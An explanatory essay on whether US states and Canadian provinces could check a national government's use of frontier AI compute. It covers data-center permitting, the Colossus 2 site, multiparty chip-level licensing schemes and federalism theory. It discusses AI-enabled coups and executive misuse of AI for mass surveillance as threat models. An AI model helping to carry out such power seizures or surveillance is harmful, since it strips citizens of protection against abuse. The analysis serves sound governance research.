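# State and provincial governments as a check on national control of frontier AI compute

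## How power over a data center is divided in a federal country

In a federal country, the constitution gives the national and regional governments powers of their own. In the United States and Canada, this division affects data centers, the buildings that house large numbers of networked computers. Companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in a handful of very large data centers. Each of these is in a state or province whose government has a say over the land under it, public safety around it, and often the electricity that feeds it. A president or prime minister who wanted to use the computers might therefore need that government's agreement. Whether they would need it, in law or in practice, depends on what each level of government controls.

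### What frontier compute is, and why it is easier to govern than software

Compute means computing power, and frontier compute means the large clusters of AI chips that developers use to train the most capable models (adjusting them on huge amounts of data until they work) and run them for users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts a group of nearby buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and run chips specialized for AI. The buildings are usually less than 10 kilometers apart.

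Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, estimates that three sites exceed the average electricity draw of the city of San Diego, about 800 megawatts, with their computing hardware alone, excluding cooling: Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle in Indiana at about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 in Memphis at about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is too imprecise to establish which of the three is largest. The ranking also changes quickly, since the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

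*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments can control AI hardware more easily than software. Datasets, algorithms and finished models are information, which anyone who has it can easily copy. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, however, is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time. Whoever physically holds it decides how it connects to the outside world, and can shut everyone else out simply by disconnecting the network or the power. Chips can also be counted, and very few firms make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces the large majority of the most advanced ones.

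Large clusters are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a database built largely from satellite images and public permits, at a time when companies disclosed little about their sites. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub* relies on a July satellite image showing 720 Tesla Megapacks, which are large industrial batteries, about which few other details were available. Outsiders can estimate roughly how much hardware a building can run from its rows of cooling fans, but they can't tell whether that hardware is training a chatbot or sorting intercepted mail.

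Control of large data centers is also less effective over small-scale use of a model than over training and large-scale use. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster, but a single copy of the finished model runs on relatively little hardware, and anyone who steals the model can run it elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues expect control of compute to work less well on small deployments.

### The worry about one commander

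Frontier compute is dangerous in a government's hands because it can be used in bulk. Suppose the national executive (the president or prime minister and the departments, military and agencies under them) alone controlled the frontier compute in its territory. It could use AI to read and sort the communications of a whole population, which would otherwise take more analysts than any agency employs. It could run cyber operations on a similar scale, against foreign targets or its own citizens. It could also give AI systems the work of officials who might refuse an unlawful order. An order to jail political opponents depends on many clerks, prosecutors and soldiers, any of whom can refuse, leak it or resign. Software that does their jobs removes that obstacle, unless someone has designed it to refuse such orders and the executive cannot change the design.

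Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through compute. A government that can deny others access to chips can use the same means to reserve them for itself.

The US executive's actions so far have been milder than these possibilities. It has become a customer of the companies with the compute and has gone to court on behalf of one of them. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that the Pentagon awarded xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025. A year later, the Justice Department moved to intervene in a pollution lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's Colossus 2 data center. It argued that shutting them down would threaten national security, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore that Grok, xAI's model, was one of only four proprietary frontier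 models able to support national-security work. The court turned the department down, but the attempt suggests how hard Washington might fight a state that tried to cut off such a site.

### Who decides what in the United States

The US Constitution lists the powers of the federal government and leaves the rest to the states. The largest of the remaining powers is the police power, a state's general authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare, including the use of land. Cities and counties zone land and issue building permits under this power because state law lets them, and a state legislature can withdraw that authority.

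States have recently used this authority both to promote and to restrict data centers. West Virginia prohibited counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, while New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order temporarily halting construction of new ones. In Utah, a county commission voted to advance a 40,000-acre project over local protests. Some states also have an energy commission that decides where large electricity users may connect to the grid, and so has considerable influence over where data centers go.

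Under federal supremacy, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. The displacement of state law by valid federal law on the same matter is called preemption. To be valid, a federal law must rest on one of the powers listed in the Constitution. A president's policy statement does not displace a state law by itself. Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, states may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or its contractors.

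Canada's arrangement has a similar shape. Its constitution assigns municipalities, property and the generation of electricity to the provinces.

### One site: Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis, Tennessee, just north of the Mississippi line. It belongs to SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed it in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the site has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s (the Nvidia chip usually used as a unit of comparison), at a capital cost of about $36 billion. A different mix of governments decides on each thing the site needs.

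| What the site needs | Who approves it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Memphis and Shelby County authorities, under Tennessee law | Local |
| Grid connection | Tennessee Valley Authority; Memphis Light, Gas and Water for what the city utility supplies | Federal; local |
| On-site generation | Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality, under the federal Clean Air Act | State |
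| Water | Tennessee, for recycled wastewater; the city utility supplies aquifer water | State; local |
| Chips | Nobody, for a purchase inside the country; the Commerce Department, for exports | None; federal |

Local authorities had less say over land use than they might have had, because the company started from an existing building of about a million square feet, which Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* dates to 2023. A buyer of a finished warehouse may need building permits but no rezoning. Officials who hoped to bargain over the construction also had only months to do so. According to Epoch AI's reconstruction, crews began clearing land beside the building in February 2025, the first cluster was running by October, and the site reached 946 megawatts in June 2026.

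The grid connection in this case is unusual. In most of the country, a state commission oversees the utility that serves a large customer, but Memphis lies in the territory of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company that the federal government owns and whose board the president appoints. TVA's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (2026) gave notice of a board meeting in Memphis on August 20, 2026. At that meeting, the board approved more than 100 megawatts for MZX Tech, the SpaceXAI affiliate that owns the land, and made it a direct customer, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). On November 30, The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that the connection was official. Musk had said the day before that it would supply almost a gigawatt, a figure TVA had not confirmed.

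Both utilities have said they have a duty to supply power. When Musk's company sought power for its first Memphis site in 2024, TVA's chief executive at the time, Jeff Lyash, said that TVA had to meet the city utility's request and that "our answer will always be yes", though TVA could set the timing and the conditions, according to the Louisville public radio station LPM (2024). The city utility told the NAACP that federal law obliged it to serve any customer in its territory, the Tri-State Defender reported. Lyash was talking about TVA's duty to local power companies, so his remark may not apply to a direct customer such as MZX Tech. But TVA has shown no wish to refuse. Its announcement after the August meeting, TVA (2026), presents the board's decisions as advancing the nation's "AI and energy dominance".

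Until the TVA link, Colossus 2 ran on gas turbines in a different state. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, xAI bought a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, after pushback in Memphis, and generated power there. Epoch AI suggests that the company may have wanted faster approval. The Shelby County Health Department, which approved the turbines at the first Colossus site, would have decided on the permit if the new ones had been in Memphis. Mississippi state regulators decided instead, and in March 2026 they voted to permit a plant with 41 turbines (TechRepublic, *Elon Musk's AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash*). They had also treated the temporary, trailer-mounted units as exempt from air permits, a view that a federal judge has since declined to follow (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit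 over Mississippi gas turbines*).

Water matters less here than at many sites, because Colossus 2 cools its chips with air. Tennessee has permitted a plant that will treat up to 13.5 million gallons of city sewage a day and supply cooling water to xAI and two other companies. The plant is meant to spare the aquifer under Memphis, according to a fact sheet from the State of Tennessee (2025). A company needs no government's permission to buy chips for use inside the United States. Federal export controls govern which chips can be sent to other countries.

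Tennessee, where the chips are, approves little directly. Its agencies appear in the table only once, for recycled water, although the state legislature could take over the zoning and permitting it now leaves to Memphis. Mississippi had more leverage for most of 2026. According to Cleanview, when the NAACP asked a court in May to shut down the turbines, the company answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The more power the TVA connection carries, the more it will reduce Mississippi's leverage, and approval for that connection is federal. Memphis is unusual in this respect because TVA serves only Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states.

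### Where the machines are and where the company is

The host state of a data center is the state where it is located. The home state of an AI developer is the state where the company is based or incorporated, and it may host very little of that company's compute. People often confuse the two and assume that a state with AI companies also hosts their AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of the world's large clusters, cautions that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because customers access many clusters remotely through cloud services.

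At Colossus 2, for example, SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Epoch AI lists three users: SpaceXAI itself, the coding-tool company Cursor, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. SpaceX trains its own Grok 5 there. According to SpaceX's securities filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic's rent for capacity at the two Colossus sites is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the total and notes that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware, but its engineers can run Claude on machines in Tennessee without going there.

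The state that regulates a developer and the state that hosts its data center therefore have different powers. California can set rules for what Anthropic must test and disclose, and penalties for lying. Those rules can apply to the company's models wherever they run, but no California official can cut the power to a rack in Memphis. Tennessee has authority over the building and the people who operate it, and could in principle order them to disconnect equipment. That is as close as a government can get, without owning the chips, to the physical control that Sastry and colleagues describe. But Tennessee has much less insight into what a tenant's model is doing on those chips, and if it did stop the machines, Anthropic would still have chips to use in New Carlisle, Indiana. A host state can deny someone the use of a particular cluster, but the model is software, and its owner can run copies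 on other chips elsewhere.

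## What it means for a state to hold a key

A keyholder is a body whose consent the national executive needs, in law or in fact, before it can use frontier compute for a given purpose. Many governments have some power over data centers, but few of those powers meet this definition. For example, a host state that shuts a data center may deny a federal agency the building, and perhaps delay it by some days, but the state gains no say over what the agency does, because a model can run on chips elsewhere.

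### Four tests

A host state holds a key over some use of compute if four things are true:

1. The compute cannot run for that purpose without the state's consent.
2. The state can withdraw its consent while the compute is in use.
3. The national executive cannot override a refusal in time.
4. The state decides independently of the national executive.

A state's consent may be necessary because the law requires it, as with a permit, or because the state can physically stop the machines, as with control of the circuit breaker. An executive willing to break the law could ignore the permit requirement, but only if the company's engineers did too, and they would risk state prosecution. Control of the breaker is harder to ignore, but using it shuts down the whole site. Cutting the power to Colossus 2 over something the Pentagon was doing there would also cut off Anthropic and Cursor, so a state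 would hesitate to do it.

The power to withdraw consent matters because an abuse may begin years after the state approved the site. When officials approve a site, they know who is building it and roughly how much electricity it will draw, but they can't know what a later president will want to use it for.

How fast an override must be depends on the operation. Suppose a president wants to use AI to find and intimidate opposition organizers in the two weeks before an election, and a federal court takes three weeks to set aside the state's refusal. The override comes too late, so the state has blocked the operation. If the same president wants permanent surveillance, a three-week delay matters little. "In time" therefore means before the operation loses its point, and a state can hold a key over urgent uses but not over ones that can wait.

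The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shows why independence needs its own test. Once Colossus 2 relies on its grid connection, TVA could stop most of the site by disconnecting it. But the president appoints TVA's board, so TVA's power over the site is no protection against the president.

### Powers that fall short of a key

A state that can block construction of a data center has real power over it, but loses most of that power once the data center opens. New York's halt on new construction doesn't affect clusters that are already running. The veto still matters somewhat when an operator wants to expand. The largest sites grow so quickly that one that can't expand soon falls behind the frontier, though its existing machines keep running.

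A delay is a temporary refusal. It can defeat an operation that has to happen this month, but it only makes a less urgent one harder to carry out. Companies also avoid delays by going elsewhere, as xAI seems to have done when it went to Mississippi for its turbines.

Under a reporting duty, a developer must tell the state what it has done or plans to do, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. The duty is still useful to a government that holds a key by other means. Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone with a vote over a computing job needs to know its relevant features, some of which may be commercially or personally sensitive. If a host state can't see what each job is for, it can't block surveillance jobs without blocking all the others.

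In a lawsuit, the state (or anyone else with standing) asks a judge to stop the machines. The court makes that decision, and the machines usually keep running until it orders them stopped. The turbines at Southaven kept running after the NAACP asked a court to shut them down.

These powers can be stronger in combination. A permit that expires every year and requires reports on what the site is doing comes much closer to a key than a permit that lasts for the life of the building.

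### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to require several parties' agreement before a large computation runs comes from writing about chips, which hardly mentions federalism. Sastry and colleagues describe dividing control of a "start switch" among several parties. Engineers would modify the chips to begin a job only when every party has signed it cryptographically, using a secret key to produce a signature that others can check but not forge. The scheme would cover the riskiest training runs and the riskiest inference jobs, in which a finished model does work for a user. Covering inference matters for abuse by an executive because mass surveillance is mainly inference. Within one country, they suggest giving the control rights to government regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

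They compare this to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorized person to open. These locks are a weaker model for checking a president than they seem, because the people who operate them serve in a chain of command that ends with the president. The locks guard against a thief or a rogue officer, but not against the president. A regulator whom the president can dismiss would have the same defect.

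Sastry and colleagues call their proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. They also raise the main objection to it, which is that shared control gives every veto holder enormous power over useful work, even though it makes it harder for one actor to do something reckless alone. Well-meant vetoes have often blocked the progress they were supposed to protect.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) includes multiparty control in a proposed treaty among the countries that make advanced chips, and calls it "akin to distributing a veto". The measure is partly meant to discourage smuggling, because a stolen chip is useless to someone who can't get the required signatures.

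*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes the mechanism in more detail. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip would check for an operating license before allowing certain kinds of work, such as very large training runs. Designers could have the processor accept a license from any one of several governments, or require signatures from all or a majority of them. The licenses would expire, which Petrie and colleagues argue is the only reliable way to build a remote off switch. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a message telling it to stop, but blocking messages would not keep a license from expiring.

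A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), discusses who would sign. In its basic design, a small set of major countries must all approve any change to the rules built into the chips, and each version of the rules expires after a set period, for example three months. A single country could then withhold its signature and let every chip lock down until it won concessions. To prevent this, the paper proposes letting a majority extend the existing rules while negotiations continue. It also considers deliberately keeping the veto, so that AI development would go ahead only with the consent of every major party. Chips that serve existing users could run under separate rules, so that a deadlock over research wouldn't shut down hospitals.

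That paper also describes a license for each chip, issued by the government of the jurisdiction where the chip's owner intends to use it. This is the closest thing in this literature to a host state's key. The paper warns that the licensing government would gain substantial power over individual users and might abuse it.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares the three multiparty proposals, finds no prototype of any of them and gives the idea the lowest of four feasibility ratings. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories or what should happen when one of them doesn't respond. If silence counts as consent after a deadline, a slow office loses its veto, but if it counts as refusal, a single office that stops functioning can block every action that needs its signature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-level controls in general would take 18 months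 to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to be present in enough chips.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a head of state, a general or a company's leaders seize power without the human supporters that coups have always needed. One of its remedies is to spread authority over AI more widely. Companies would have strong independent boards, and their contracts with governments would let either side veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. Countries could also share control, as in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States each promised not to use the atomic bomb against a third party without the other's consent. Forethought thinks the contracts are the most promising option because they are fairly easy to arrange and would address much of the risk.

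None of these proposals names US states or Canadian provinces as keyholders. The chip papers use "states" to mean countries. Applying the idea to Tennessee or Quebec is an extension, and it changes two things.

One difference between a cryptographic key and a state's power to shut down a data center is what happens when nobody acts. A chip that needs a signature stays off until the key holder signs, whereas a data center stays on until the state intervenes. To intervene, a governor has to notice the abuse, decide to act, and find an official who will carry out the order.

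A signature requirement can also cover a job wherever it runs, while a host state's power ends at its border. In practice, the host states together resemble the loosest version of the license scheme, in which any one government's approval is enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends that version to protect users, because all the approvers must act together to switch anyone off. A president using the compute would get the same protection.

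### The constitutional case

The argument for using states to check national power is much older. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison claimed that Americans would have a "double security" because they would divide power between the national government and the states, and then among the branches of each. The two levels of government would control each other, and each government's branches would control it from within.

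Madison also set out what a check needs to work. Officials must have both the constitutional means to resist and a personal motive to do so, since the power to refuse has no effect if they don't want to use it. They should owe neither their appointment nor their pay to the people they are supposed to restrain. He was writing about the branches of a single government, but the standard also suits states. Governors easily meet the condition on appointment, because a president can neither appoint nor dismiss them. They are less independent financially, because federal grants fund a good part of every state's budget. Young (2025), in *States in the Separation of Powers*, adds a modern reason to take states' independence seriously, which is that a state, unlike a federal agency or an interest group, is a complete government with its own democratic legitimacy and its own ways of holding officials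 to account.

Madison's *The Federalist 46* (1788), published eight days earlier, describes how states can resist. When the federal government does something unpopular in a state, the people there can refuse to cooperate with federal officers, the governor can show disapproval, and the legislature can put obstacles in the way. This resistance would be a difficulty in any state, a serious impediment in a large one, and more than the federal government would want to face in several neighboring states at once. These methods make federal action slower and more expensive but can't veto it, and they work better as more states join in.

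Madison estimated that the country could support an army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, which would face a militia of nearly half a million led by officers the states appointed. His argument assumes that a government needs people to coerce people. Forethought fears that AI could make this false by replacing soldiers and officials. The number of people a state could muster would then matter less, and the computers on its territory would matter more. The strongest reason to extend Madison's argument to data centers is that, if coercion comes to depend on compute, dividing compute among governments would provide some of the protection that dividing soldiers once did.

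American states today often resist the federal government from within the programs they help run. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken (2009), in *Uncooperative Federalism*, describe states that dissent by using powers the federal government gave them, which they call the power of the servant. They trace this power to three sources: the federal government depends on states to run its programs, state and federal officials work closely together, and state officials answer to both the federal government and their own states. Some states helping to carry out the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 11, 2001 attacks, refused to enforce the parts they thought unconstitutional. Others have used their role under federal environmental law to push federal officials to adopt new positions.

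Mississippi's state regulator issues the permit for the Southaven turbines under the federal Clean Air Act, so the operator has to go through the state. But Congress gave states that role and can take it back. A state's authority over land is harder to remove because it doesn't come from Congress, though a valid federal law can still override it.

Bulman-Pozen (2012), in *Federalism as a Safeguard of the Separation of Powers*, applies the argument specifically to the president. When a state and the federal executive disagree about how to administer a law, the state can claim that its reading is truer to what Congress wanted. The executive then has to defend itself in the same terms, and the state can call on Congress or the courts for help. Bulman-Pozen thinks this is more practical than many proposed checks because it uses conditions that other reformers try to fight, including broad delegations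 of power and polarized parties. The state gains an argument and some allies but no power to stop anything, so this kind of check fails the test of consent unless the statute also requires the state's approval, as a few do.

The close ties between state and federal government also make a state's independence harder to judge. Bulman-Pozen observes in *From Sovereignty and Process to Administration and Politics* (2014) that the two are now more integrated than separate. A state official who runs a federal program with federal colleagues may know exactly where to apply pressure but may also have a great deal to lose by doing so.

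### The argument in five premises

The case for host states as keyholders rests on five claims:

1. States control something that frontier compute needs.
2. Their control reaches how the compute is used as well as whether anyone may build it.
3. Washington cannot quickly override that control.
4. States would use it against abuse.
5. The cost of divergent state rules is bearable.

If all five claims hold, host states can check a national executive's use of AI with acceptable downsides. The claims about control, use and override match the first three tests, and if any of them fails, a state's refusal accomplishes little. The claim about willingness requires more than independence, because a governor who is free to refuse may still approve of what the president is doing, or prefer the tax revenue.

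The claim about drawbacks concerns whether the states' power is worth keeping. States could pass every other test and still be a poor check if they blocked useful work as readily as abuse, or if a developer had to satisfy dozens of conflicting rules. Someone could therefore accept the other four claims, reject this one, and conclude that the states' power is real and that Congress should remove it.

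The claims can also be true in some cases and false in others. A state might control the electricity at one site but not another, or be able to stop a training run that takes months but not a cyber operation that takes an afternoon.

### An example with four states

Suppose that four states host 4, 3, 2 and 1 gigawatts of frontier compute, and that each has a perfect key to its own sites. The national executive wants to run an operation that needs 3 gigawatts. A state that refuses removes only its own share, and the executive looks for the 3 gigawatts elsewhere. The operation stops only if the consenting states hold less than 3 gigawatts between them.

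Each of the four states can consent or refuse, which gives sixteen possible outcomes. The executive gets less than the 3 gigawatts it needs in three of them: when no state consents, when only the 1-gigawatt state does, and when only the 2-gigawatt state does. If those two states both consent, they supply exactly 3 gigawatts and the operation runs. If each state independently refuses an abuse with probability 0.5, all sixteen outcomes are equally likely, so the states stop the abuse in 3 of 16 cases, or about 19%.

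If the law instead requires every state to sign, wherever the operation runs, the operation goes ahead only when all four consent. The states then stop it 15 times in 16, or 94% of the time, even though each state is no more likely to refuse than before.

States will also refuse things they should allow. If each wrongly refuses a legitimate use with probability 0.1, the chance that the consenting states together have less than 3 gigawatts is 0.1⁴ + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.19%. If all four must sign, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The table also includes two intermediate rules.

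| What the operation needs | Abuses stopped | Legitimate uses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of the 10 gigawatts, in any consenting states | 19% | 0.19% |
| 7 of the 10 gigawatts, in any consenting states | 69% | 12% |
| Signatures from any three of the four states | 69% | 5% |
| Signatures from all four states | 94% | 34% |

Madison thought a president with an absolute veto over Congress might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Requiring every state's signature makes up for timid states, because any one of them can refuse, but it also leaves the country exposed to unreasonable ones.

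The second row shows that a host state's power grows with the size of the operation. An executive that needed all 10 gigawatts would need all four states, so each could block the operation as if the law required its signature. An executive that needed only 3 gigawatts could get them from either of the two largest hosts alone. The three largest US sites are in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas, so an operation that could fit inside any one of them has at least three states to choose from, if the executive can get the chips there from whoever is using them. Host states are therefore better placed to check an enormous training run, or AI deployed across the whole government, than a smaller operation that might do just as much harm.

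A vote of three states in four stops as many abuses as the 7-gigawatt rule while blocking fewer than half as many legitimate uses. But enforcing a vote requires a statute or a new kind of chip, whereas the capacity rules describe what happens if states simply use their power over their own sites.

All of these figures assume that the states decide independently. But governors belong to national parties, and a governor's view of whether a president is abusing power depends heavily on whether they share a party. If all four states always decided alike, they would stop half of all abuses and block a tenth of legitimate uses under every rule in the table. For the 3-gigawatt operation, the share of abuses stopped would rise from 19% to 50%, because states that refuse would refuse together. With four required signatures, it would fall from 94% to 50%, because the four states would in effect make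 a single decision.

Party loyalty also changes how likely each state is to refuse. If the 3-gigawatt state always sides with the president and the others still decide by coin toss, the chance of stopping the 3-gigawatt operation drops from 19% to zero, because the president needs no other state's consent. If four signatures are required, it drops only to 88%. States governed by the other party may be quicker to refuse an abuse, which is how Bulman-Pozen can treat polarized parties as a resource, but they may also be quicker to refuse legitimate uses.

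Madison expected the states to act together against the federal government. He wrote that an ambitious federal encroachment would alarm every state government and that all of them would join the common cause. That is plausible if state officials see themselves mainly as rivals of the federal government. But officials who see themselves mainly as members of the president's party won't join, and under the capacity rule the president needs only one allied state with a large enough data center.

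## Land-use permits and construction bans

In most of the United States, a company that wants to build a data center on private land needs permission from local officials, and usually from a state agency too. At some steps in the process, officials can turn a project down because they think it is a bad idea, but at others they must approve any plan that follows the rules.

### From an empty site to a running building

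Whether a company can build a data center on a site depends first on the local zoning code, which divides a town or county into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If the list for an industrial district includes data centers, the company can build there by right, meaning officials must approve a plan that meets the written standards. Elsewhere the code may allow data centers only with a special-use permit. A board then holds a hearing, judges whether the project suits the site, and can attach conditions on matters such as noise, height and generator testing. If the code doesn't allow data centers on the land at all, the company must ask the elected council to rezone it, and council members have wide freedom to vote no. Some places have no zoning. Texas counties, for instance, have almost no power to zone land outside city limits.

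Some states, including New York and California, require agencies to study a project's environmental effects before deciding whether to approve it. Most states don't require this for private projects, but a data center there may still need state permits for its generators' exhaust, the water it discharges or the wetlands it fills.

For a building permit, an official checks the plans against the building code. When the work is finished, an inspector confirms that the building matches the plans and issues a certificate of occupancy, without which nobody may lawfully use it. Details vary by state and town, but the usual pattern is this:

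| Step | Freedom to refuse | Conditions | Withdrawal after opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | Wide | Often, by agreement with the developer | Rarely affects an existing building |
| Special-use permit | Moderate; reasons must concern the site | Yes | For breach of a condition, after a hearing |
| Environmental permits | Moderate | Yes, on emissions and water | For violations; some also expire |
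| Building permit | Narrow | Compliance with the code | No longer matters once work is finished |
| Certificate of occupancy | Narrow | Mainly on temporary certificates | If the building is unsafe or the certificate was issued in error |

Officials have the most freedom at the beginning, before the company has spent much, and the least at the end.

### How much local opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition to data centers. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* estimates that this opposition blocked or delayed projects worth at least $156 billion in 2025, although the same page elsewhere gives the figure as $152 billion. The pace then rose, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the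 second quarter, but those were more than half of the large developments the group began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). By then the group had found 843 opposition groups, in every state except Hawaii.

These totals overstate how much computing power local governments have blocked. They include delayed projects as well as rejected ones, and a company rejected in one county can apply in another. Chips also account for much of a frontier data center's announced value, and they can be installed elsewhere.

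Local officials approve very large projects against their residents' wishes. The Regulatory Review reports that commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously in the spring of 2026 to advance a 40,000-acre project, citing national security as well as the economy. Officials who welcome a site on national security grounds seem unlikely to object later when the military uses it.

### New York's pause and Maine's veto

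A state can also stop construction statewide. Maine came close to doing so in April 2026, and New York did so on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62. New York's legislature has also passed a stricter bill.

| | New York order | New York bill | Maine bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center covered | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| What stops | State environmental permits | Certain permits for large data centers | All state and local applications |
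| Length | Until a state study is finished | One year | Until November 1, 2027 |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed, not signed | Vetoed April 24 |

Hochul's order requires the state's environmental agency to stop work on permit applications that weren't complete on the day she signed. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research are exempt.

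The order doesn't restrict local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary permit from the environmental agency can go ahead. It covers expansions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), so it could affect the more than 130 data centers already operating in the state. Any new frontier site would be far above the threshold, since Colossus 2 draws about nineteen times the threshold amount.

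The legislature passed its bill on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an executive order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that six months after the vote, the bill had not yet reached her desk and its supporters were rallying for her signature.

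Maine's bill would have been broader, because it bound towns as well as state agencies. *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a ban on accepting any application to build or operate a new data center of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill over one project, a $550 million data center in the town of Jay, where a paper mill had closed in 2023. In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* (Maine Governor's Office), she called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. The bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto, according to *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

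Other states have mostly proposed bans without enacting them. Fortune (2026) reported that by July, legislators in at least a dozen had proposed moratoria, which had made little progress, though some counties and towns had imposed their own. Beveridge & Diamond also list a Texas moratorium, dated August 3 and pending a state audit, among the bans that states are considering or drafting.

A construction ban can also weaken states' role as keyholders, because a state that hosts no frontier compute has no say over its use. If the states most suspicious of data centers keep them out, the compute ends up in the states least likely to object to how it is used. In the earlier example, four states host 4, 3, 2 and 1 gigawatts, and an abusive operation needs 3. Suppose the two largest hosts are cautious and would each refuse with probability 0.8, while the other two would each refuse with probability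 0.2. The operation stops if both large states refuse and at least one small state does too, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 23% of the time. If the cautious states had instead banned data centers and the other two hosted 5 gigawatts each, both would have to refuse to stop the operation, which would happen only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

### A town's power belongs to its state

Towns and counties handle most of these disputes, but their authority comes from the state. The US Supreme Court held in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907) that the federal Constitution lets a state expand or take away its cities' powers as it likes. Many state constitutions now grant cities a degree of self-government, called home rule, but a legislature can usually still override cities on matters that concern the whole state.

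West Virginia's law against local limits on data centers is the clearest example of a state overriding its local governments. The legislature justified the law partly by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review, which is the national-security argument the federal government uses. Other states have left local permits in place but require faster decisions or restrict the grounds for refusal. Florida's governor, by contrast, has proposed a law that would expressly let local governments prohibit data centers, according to *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (Geltzer, 2026).

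A town can therefore block construction only as long as its state legislature lets it. This matters most where a city and its state support different parties. A president who met resistance from a city council could ask a friendly legislature to remove the council's authority. That might take a few weeks if the legislature was in session and months if it wasn't, so the council could still block something urgent. West Virginia has not permanently given up any state power, since a later legislature could restore the counties' powers or restrict data centers directly.

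### After the building opens

Under the doctrine of vested rights, a data center owner who has gone far enough with an approved project may finish and use it even if the government later changes the rules. States differ on how far the owner must have gone. In New York, the owner must have done substantial work and spent substantial money under a valid permit. In Utah, a complete application that follows the existing rules is generally enough, unless a compelling public interest weighs against the project or the locality had already begun to change those rules.

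A town that wrongly revokes a building permit can be liable for damages. In *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996), a New York town revoked the permit for an industrial building after residents objected, then changed its zoning to keep the building out. The state's highest court restored the permit and upheld damages against the town. A finished data center has an even stronger claim. If the town later bans data centers from the district, the existing one normally becomes a lawful nonconforming use, which can continue but can't freely expand.

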